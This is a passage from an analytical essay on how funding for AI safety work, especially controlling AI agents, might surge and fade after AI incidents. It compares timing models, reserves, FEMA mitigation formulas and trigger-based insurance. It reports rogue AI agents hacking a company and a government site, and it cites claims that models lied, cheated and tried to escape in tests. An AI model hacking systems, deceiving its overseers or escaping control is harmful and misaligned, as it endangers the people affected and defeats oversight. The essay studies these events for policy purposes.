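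In the middle case, changing only the size of the government surge to its low or high value gives a total of $1.3 billion or $5.2 billion. Changing only the share gives $1.4 billion or $2.5 billion, and changing only the half-life gives $1.8 billion or $2.1 billion. A forecaster with limited time should therefore study the size of the surge and where the money would go rather than the half-life.

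The average of the cases is a poor number to plan on. If the low, middle and high cases have chances of 40%, 45% and 15% (also assumed), the average is $3.7 billion, and three-quarters of it comes from the high case. An organisation that planned on its share of $3.7 billion would have an 85% chance of receiving less than it planned for.

### Why the rise could be larger or last longer

AI incidents may come often enough for their effects on funding to overlap. After the attack in July, a rogue OpenAI model reportedly hacked an Australian government health statistics site, and the PHP flaws followed in October. If an identical event happened every year and the temporary funding had a half-life of two years, it would build up to about 3.4 times the amount one event brings. If people grew used to such events, so that each brought half as much as the last, the funding would peak at about 1.2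 times the amount from the first event.

The danger from AI is also likely to grow. A few years without a flood can justify a lower estimate of flood risk, but AI systems change, so a year without an incident is weaker evidence about the next year's models. Funders who understand this would have less reason to cut back.

Finally, many of the new donors work in AI and already know the field. An Anthropic engineer, for example, may know the researchers who need money. Such donors may also prefer grantees who share their employer's view of the danger.

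### Why it could be smaller

Industry opposition will probably be a bigger obstacle to new rules than to larger budgets, though by some estimates companies will spend over $1 trillion on AI in 2026, which gives them reason to oppose both. Britain's technology trade body called for more money for the government's testing institute and welcomed the increase. Tests can reassure customers, and they cost companies little as long as nobody has to act on the results.

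Diversion to cyber defence looks like a bigger problem. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* predicts this as the most likely response to an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure. It quotes Anthropic's argument that the abilities that make its models useful to attackers also make them crucial for defence. Each attack is a reason to buy more AI until that argument fails, which the essay predicts will happen eventually if attacks keep succeeding.

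Governments might also respond by trying to get ahead of a rival, as the United States did after Sputnik. The essay's example is Maven, which helps the American armed forces find targets and has an estimated 80,000 users. Officers who see how much faster they work with it are likely to want more of it. If a hostile country used AI agents in an attack, the public would blame that country, and money would go to weapons.

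People may also disagree about what happened. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, and when the essay appeared, nobody had confirmed whether AI played a part. The imagined hospital event avoids this problem because the developer keeps good logs and publishes what it finds in them, but a company facing lawsuits over 20 deaths might do neither.

### Would people know how to use a warning?

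Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, doubt that a warning would help much. In *Will there be warning shots?*, published in the book's online supplement in August 2025, they argue that a clear warning may never come. AI models had already lied, cheated and tried to escape in tests, and the response was a "collective shrug", partly because the tests were contrived and the behaviour was rare. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a system capable of defeating humanity wouldn't make a clumsy first attempt, so any visible disaster would come from a weaker system, and companies could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself.

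They also think people respond badly to shocks. Many scientists consider it possible that COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident, yet the pandemic didn't lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The supplement notes, however, that by 2025 the American government seemed inclined to stop funding such experiments. AI failures are also harder to understand than some earlier engineering failures. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable cause and redesigned the spacecraft. AI developers can't trace bad behaviour to a faulty part, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

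The events of 2026 weaken the first part of this argument. The July attack hit a real company, and three months later Britain was paying for a unit to deal with rogue agents, so it was not ignored. Yudkowsky and Soares also set a much higher standard than funding, since they want governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. Governments can fall short of that and still fund several hundred researchers.

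Yudkowsky and Soares accept that warnings can sometimes be useful. Their example is the invasion of Iraq. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government, and they used the attacks of September 2001 to do it, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people who want a good response to an AI disaster need to prepare it now. The funding record supports this conclusion. Britain could act quickly because it already had a testing institute, and Nunn and Lugar succeeded because they had a plan.

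Their argument is strongest on what the money would buy. Most of the British package went to biosecurity and cyber defence, much as they would have expected. If nobody can explain why agents break out, even the high case's $18.7 billion could leave the main problem unsolved. These are good reasons to keep the government share in the middle case at 30% or below, but weaker reasons to lower the surge itself.

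### Delay and the pace of AI

Britain announced its funding three months after the July attack. If spending starts with the new financial year in April 2027, the total delay will be about nine months. The first American budget that officials could shape in response to the attack begins fifteen months after it.

AI can change a lot in that time. Between OpenAI's confirmation in July and Britain's announcement in October, AI models found flaws serious enough to take government websites offline. Forecasts of AI's abilities can also go out of date within months. Coefficient Giving cites a survey in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if AI matched top virologists on certain laboratory problems. Leading models reached some of those abilities months later.

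Whether delays in funding matter more than its decay depends on how soon the next danger arrives. The table compares two improvements, using all new government money in the middle case.

| Spent within | Middle case | If the delay is six months shorter | If the half-life is twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years of the event | $0.9bn | $1.3bn (+42%) | $0.9bn (+6%) |
| 10 years of the event | $4.6bn | $4.8bn (+4%) | $5.9bn (+27%) |

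People who expect far more dangerous agents within two years should care mostly about how quickly funding arrives, while those who expect a decade of gradual progress should care more about sustaining it, as people do for pandemics and asteroids. Even this comparison understates the harm from delay if progress is fast, because late funding may pay for tests of systems that companies have already replaced.

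In the middle case, companies and private donors, not governments, provide about $230 million for work on controlling agents in the first year. Their ability to pay would fall most if the event also lowered AI share prices.

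## When to spend, what to hold back and how to make funding last

A funder who expects funding to surge after the next event can spend now, save money until the event, or pay for people and plans that would help the field use the new money well. Saving is usually the weakest choice, because a reserve becomes useful just when governments and other donors are also spending more. The main exception is a small reserve that the funder can spend before anyone else's money arrives.

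### Before the event or after it

Suppose the benefit of work on a risk grows with the logarithm of the field's total yearly spending. Each doubling of spending then does the same amount of good, and the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the total. If an event quadruples the total, a dollar does four times as much good before the event as after it. Saving makes sense only if the event opens up opportunities at least four times as good as those available before it.

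That is possible. After an incident, officials may take advice that they ignored a week earlier, and research on the system that caused it may be worth far more than research on older systems. But the event may not come in time. Let p be the chance that it does, and v the value that a saved dollar keeps if it doesn't, compared with a dollar spent today. To justify saving, opportunities after the event must be at least k times as good as today's, where

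k = 4 × (1 − (1 − p) × v) / p

| Chance of the event in time | k if a saved dollar otherwise keeps its full value | k if it keeps half | k if it keeps nothing | k if it keeps half, but the funder can spend before the surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 4 | 10 | 16 | 2.5 |

A saved dollar loses all its value if the catastrophe arrives without a warning. The last column is much lower because the field's total is still 100 in the first weeks after the event, so the fourfold penalty doesn't apply yet. In the middle case of the forecast for a larger AI warning shot, new money takes six months to arrive from foundations and a year from governments. A reserve is valuable during that gap, but it should be small. If a funder can find only $5 million of good grants in those months, most of a $50 million reserve will still be unspent when the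 other donors' money arrives.

These figures are for a small donor. A funder who provides half of the original 100 and saves all of it would cut the field's budget from 100 to 50 before the event and raise it from 400 to 450 afterwards. Even if the event were certain, opportunities would have to be almost six times as good afterwards to make up for the earlier cut.

How much money the field can use well can matter more than either figure. Suppose the surge brings the total to 400, but the field has enough good people and projects to use only 250. Another dollar of grants after the event then does almost nothing. If a dollar of training beforehand lets the field use three more dollars a year for two years, it adds about 6/250, or 0.024, if the event happens. A direct grant today adds 1/100, or 0.010. With a 50% chance of the event, the training is worth 0.012, slightly more than the direct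 grant. With a 25% chance, it is worth 0.006, and the direct grant is better unless the people trained would also do useful work without an event.

Preparation can be cheap. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* describes a $156,770 grant to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to study how the US government could spot early AI warning shots and help contain incidents. A plan based on such a study costs little to keep until it is needed, though someone has to update it as AI changes.

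### Models of the timing

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A single funder controls all the money for AI safety. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence build up but also lose value over time, and influence has a half-life of about 2.8 years. The chance that AGI goes well rises along an S-shaped curve with the amount of research and influence the funder has built up when AGI arrives.

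The best spending rate was usually between 5% and 35% of the funder's capital a year. Cook and Corlouer estimated that real funders were spending at most 3%. The best rate was highest if AGI arrived around 2030 and was hard to make safe. In most cases the best schedule did 5% to 15% better than spending only the investment returns.

Their assumptions imply a smaller penalty for waiting than logarithmic returns do. They assume that research grows as spending to the power of 0.3, so if spending rises fourfold, the research added by an extra dollar falls by a factor of 4^0.7, or about 2.6.

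The model can also include a "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive. By default, the alarm comes half a year before AGI, and the funder manages to spend only 10% of the remaining money in that time. This raises the model's measure of success by 36% compared with no alarm. If the alarm comes a year before AGI and the funder spends 20% of the money, the increase is 56%.

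Cook and Corlouer found that an alarm favoured spending more beforehand rather than saving. Part of the reason is probably that most of the saved money goes unspent. Last-minute research also builds on earlier research. In the model, doubling the research done before the alarm makes later research spending 23% more productive, whereas doubling research spending after the alarm increases its output by only about 4%.

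A warning shot differs from this alarm because it leaves the date of the danger uncertain and brings in money from other people. New donors make a saved dollar less valuable, so including them should strengthen the case for spending early. Cook and Corlouer say their model handles new donors poorly. They tried adding a predictable inflow and doubted that it would change their advice much, but a sudden burst of donations after an event could have a different effect.

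The exact percentages deserve little weight. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook chose some of them after roughly five minutes' thought. When he let nearly all of them vary, the best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. That is close to the rate in an earlier model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, which stayed below 5% even if AGI was likely to come soon.

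In a second version of Cook and Corlouer's model, the heaviest spending begins after the most likely date for AGI. A reader in the forum discussion of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* asked whether this odd result counted against the model. The result follows from assuming that the funder's resources grow faster than the chance of AGI declines. That assumption is doubtful for a movement that depends on a few fortunes.

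Newer work focuses more on what the money buys. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that detailed plans using existing safety techniques are most valuable if dangerous AI is close, while building up AI safety research in China is more valuable if dangerous AI is further off, partly because it will take a long time. Some slow work has to start now even if dangerous AI is far off. A funder could therefore sort projects by how long they take to produce results, and save money only for those that could start within weeks of an event.

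### The thermostat argument

An argument from September 2026 implies that some safety work does little lasting good, however well a funder times it. In this argument, safety effort works like a thermostat. Visible incidents make companies, governments and the public worry more, so they put more effort into safety. The extra effort reduces incidents, people worry less, and the effort falls again. A donor who pays to prevent visible incidents therefore mostly replaces work that others would have done in response to them.

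The argument doesn't apply to research on more ambitious ways to make AI safe, or on how countries could verify a treaty, because that research has little effect on the number of visible incidents today. It is strongest for safeguards that AI companies would buy anyway to protect their business. In its most extreme form, it implies that preventing small incidents is slightly harmful, because a larger warning might persuade governments to agree on a treaty.

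Suppose a donor spends $100 million on safeguards that reduce the chance of a larger warning shot by five percentage points. In the middle case of the forecast, the event would have brought in $1.9 billion for controlling AI agents, so preventing it lowers expected later funding by roughly $95 million, almost as much as the donor spent. In the low case, the event would have brought in $87 million, and the expected loss is about $4 million. The lost funding could therefore offset almost all of the donor's spending or very little of it, depending on how people respond to an event.

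This calculation leaves out the harm. About 20 people die in the imagined event, and nobody can be sure that the next uncontrolled agent's attack will be as limited. The calculation also treats money now and money later as equal, although the replacement funding would arrive months or years after the donor's and much of it would be temporary. A good safeguard could keep working after the surge in funding had faded, but changes in AI could make it obsolete.

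Past events suggest that the thermostat is unreliable. Congress rejected almost all the large preparedness plans that followed COVID-19, and Russia's nuclear threats since 2022 brought no increase in American nonproliferation funding. The response to the AI incidents of July 2026 fits the argument better, since OpenAI overhauled its training systems and Britain gave its AI Security Institute more money. But some of that response relied on people donors had already funded, such as the Redwood researchers who investigated the attack.

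A funder can take the argument seriously without letting preventable accidents happen. People respond to what they learn about a danger, so independent testing and honest reporting of near misses can raise concern before anyone gets hurt. A donor who pays for a company's safeguards could ask it to publish the problems those safeguards catch. The argument is also a good reason to check whether the company would have paid for the safeguards itself, especially soon after an incident, when the company has the most reason to pay.

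### Endowments and reserves

An endowment lets an organisation pay its costs from investment returns, so it doesn't need to raise money again when attention fades. At a return of 4% a year after inflation, a $250 million endowment provides $10 million a year. Endowments therefore suit small permanent teams, such as incident investigators, better than large programmes.

Endowments can lose value, particularly if they are invested in one company. Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion available to effective altruism, a movement of donors who try to do as much good as possible with their money. Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune accounted for $17.0 billion (53%) of that. They published their model on 24 October 2022, less than three weeks before his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. An endowment invested in one AI company's shares would carry a similar risk.

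Managers can also divert a reserve to other purposes. International Business Times UK's *'Please, Mr. President'* (2026) reports that Florida's government paid contractors more than $1.2 billion from its Emergency Preparedness and Response Fund for immigration enforcement in less than two years. That was about 70% of the fund's spending since the summer of 2025. Legally limiting a reserve to a narrow purpose makes diversion harder, but it also makes the money less useful in an unforeseen emergency.

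### Formulas that follow disaster spending

A formula can tie funding for preventing future disasters to the aid given after one. The Hazard Mitigation Grant Program, run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), gives a state mitigation money equal to a percentage of the federal aid for a major disaster. The percentage is normally up to 15% of the first $2 billion of aid, and lower for amounts above that. A disaster with $1 billion of aid could bring up to $150 million for mitigation. States can use the money against any natural hazard, so money received after a flood can fund protection against wildfires.

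A second formula supports Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), a competitive grant programme for projects undertaken before a disaster to reduce the damage it would cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Funding for FEMA Hazard Mitigation Assistance in 2025* (2026), the president may set aside for BRIC an amount equal to 6% of certain kinds of disaster aid. In the same example, that would be another $60 million.

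Both formulas are weak because the president may apply them but doesn't have to. CBS News reported that by March 2026 President Trump had gone a year without approving a request for hazard mitigation money. The Revolving Door Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of the administration, keeps a running count of disaster decisions. By 29 October 2026 it had recorded 96 major disaster declarations under Trump, and new hazard mitigation grants had been suspended since late March 2025.

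In Michigan, for example, FEMA approved relief for 37 counties after the April 2026 storms but refused the state mitigation money (Office of Governor Gretchen Whitmer, *Whitmer appeals FEMA denial of statewide disaster preparation grants*, 2026). Colorado received aid in early December for its October floods while its mitigation request was still under review (CBS News, *President approves disaster declaration for southwest Colorado areas damaged by flooding*, 2026).

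Some funding has resumed. Rumbach's *Hazard mitigation is back baby* reports that approvals fell from about $200 million a month in January 2025 to almost nothing by the middle of the year, with signs of a slow recovery in 2026. In November FEMA awarded Florida nearly $185.4 million from the programme for several past disasters, including Hurricane Ian in 2022, according to WFTV's *FEMA announces nearly $400 million for Florida disaster recovery projects* (2026). Rumbach also mentions news of granted requests, which is hard to reconcile with the Revolving Door Project's count unless those requests were for older disasters.

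FEMA announced in April 2025 that it was ending BRIC, and 20 states sued. A judge ruled in December that ending the programme was unlawful, then ordered FEMA in March 2026 to reopen applications. FEMA complied less than three weeks later, making $1 billion available (Aoun Angueira, 2026, *FEMA complies with court order to resume major disaster preparedness grant program*). The ruling doesn't oblige FEMA to award any particular grant.

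The accounts had shown earlier signs of trouble. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026) reports that FEMA had set aside no new disaster money for BRIC since March 2025, the month before it announced the closure. By late March 2026, FEMA had selected $4.6 billion of projects since 2020 but legally committed only $1 billion. Large construction projects take years to approve, but even the 2020 round had received only about half of its money.

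A reliable formula could discourage states from paying for their own protection against disasters. Prabowo (2023), in *Essays on Natural Disasters and Fiscal Resilience*, found that states received more money from other governments, mainly the federal government, two years after more severe floods. He argues that expecting this help may lead states to spend less on flood protection, though he did not show that it does. A formula that required states to contribute before a disaster would reduce this risk.

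### Laws and fees that last several years

A programme with a multi-year appropriation doesn't need a new vote every year. This helped Project BioShield survive the collapse of its largest contract, but it didn't protect BRIC, because FEMA still decided whether to award the grants. The 2021 infrastructure law gave BRIC $200 million a year from 2022 to 2026. When FEMA announced that it was closing the programme, it planned to give up about $882 million of this money.

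Mandatory spending, which continues under a standing law until Congress changes it, could last even longer. But the law should raise the amount as prices rise, or inflation will erode it, as it eroded the state preparedness grants. Congress can also take back money that an agency has not committed, as it did with pandemic funds in 2023.

Fees on an industry don't depend on taxpayers' interest in the danger, but collecting money for a purpose doesn't guarantee that it will be spent. Until fiscal 2022, premiums from the federal flood insurance programme paid for all of FEMA's Flood Mitigation Assistance grants, which reduce flood damage to insurable buildings. Congress then added $3.5 billion. FEMA invited applications in January 2025 but withdrew the invitation in February, and the Congressional Research Service found no new awards by January 2026.

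A fee on AI companies' sales could provide safety funding that grows with the industry. If those sales were $200 billion a year, a fee of 0.05% would raise $100 million, ten times the current budget of the American testing centre. But income would fall if an accident drove customers away, and an agency funded by the fee might hesitate to restrict the companies paying it. Basing the fee on the previous three years' sales would delay the fall, and paying the money to a body outside the regulator would reduce the conflict of interest.

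### Payments on a trigger

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility tried to remove official discretion from part of its funding. From July 2017 it had up to $425 million of insurance, through bonds and contracts with insurers, that would pay out when an outbreak met conditions set in advance. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), a payment for COVID-19 required, among other things:

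- at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak
- at least 250 deaths in all countries that can borrow from the World Bank, a wider group than the poorest countries eligible for the money
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- exponential growth in cases, confirmed by an independent firm.

The 12-week wait alone ruled out a payment before late March 2020. The growth test then used two weeks of data, from 31 March to 13 April, and the firm confirmed the result on 16 April. By 24 April, according to Artemis, a trade publication on catastrophe insurance, the poorest countries had 35,195 reported cases, up from 4,653 when the outbreak met the conditions. The facility received $63 million that day and $133 million on 15 May, according to the World Bank's *Financial Intermediary Funds (FIFs)*. It had passed on the full $195.84 million by 30 September, nine months after China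 reported the first cluster.

The payout was less than half of the facility's insurance. The facility had bought $150 million of cover that paid in full for a coronavirus and $275 million, mainly for influenza, that paid only a sixth. The money went to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each.

Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, so the insurance returned more than it cost. But the money came late and could pay only for response. A separate cash window, which let officials approve grants directly, had sent money within days of each approval, for a total of $61.4 million to fight two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and 2019. The World Bank didn't renew the insurance when it ended in July 2020, and closed the facility the following April. Donors later put their money into the Pandemic Fund, which makes grants for preparedness.

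A similar payment for AI incidents would need a condition that outsiders could check quickly. Requiring a developer to confirm that its agents had broken into another company's systems would have triggered the payment on 21 July 2026, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, while requiring a death would not have triggered it. It might be best to release a small first payment on early evidence and the rest after an investigation. A developer could still avoid triggering the payment by staying silent, so the law would also need to require developers to report incidents.

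| Arrangement | Main way it fails | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment or reserve | It loses value, or managers use it for something else | Most of it is in one company, or a payment falls outside its purpose |
| Formula tied to disaster spending | Officials choose not to apply it | They approve relief but leave the mitigation request pending |
| Multi-year or mandatory appropriation | Officials don't spend it, or Congress takes it back | The gap between selected projects and signed grants keeps growing |
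| Industry fee | The money sits unspent, or the payers gain influence | The balance grows while calls for applications stop |
| Payment on a trigger | It pays late or expires | Past events would have met the conditions too late, or donors hesitate to renew |

### A checklist for funders

- Estimate the chance that an event comes in time, and how much better the opportunities after it would have to be to justify waiting.
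- Limit the reserve to what you could spend well before other money arrives, and agree on the first grants in advance.
- Choose a date for spending the reserve if no event has happened.
- Pay now for people and plans that take longer to build than the surge will take to arrive.
- Before funding a safeguard, ask whether the company would buy it anyway and whether it will publish what the safeguard catches.
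- Keep the reserve in assets that would hold their value if AI shares fell.
- For any lasting arrangement, find out who can stop the payments and who could force them to resume.
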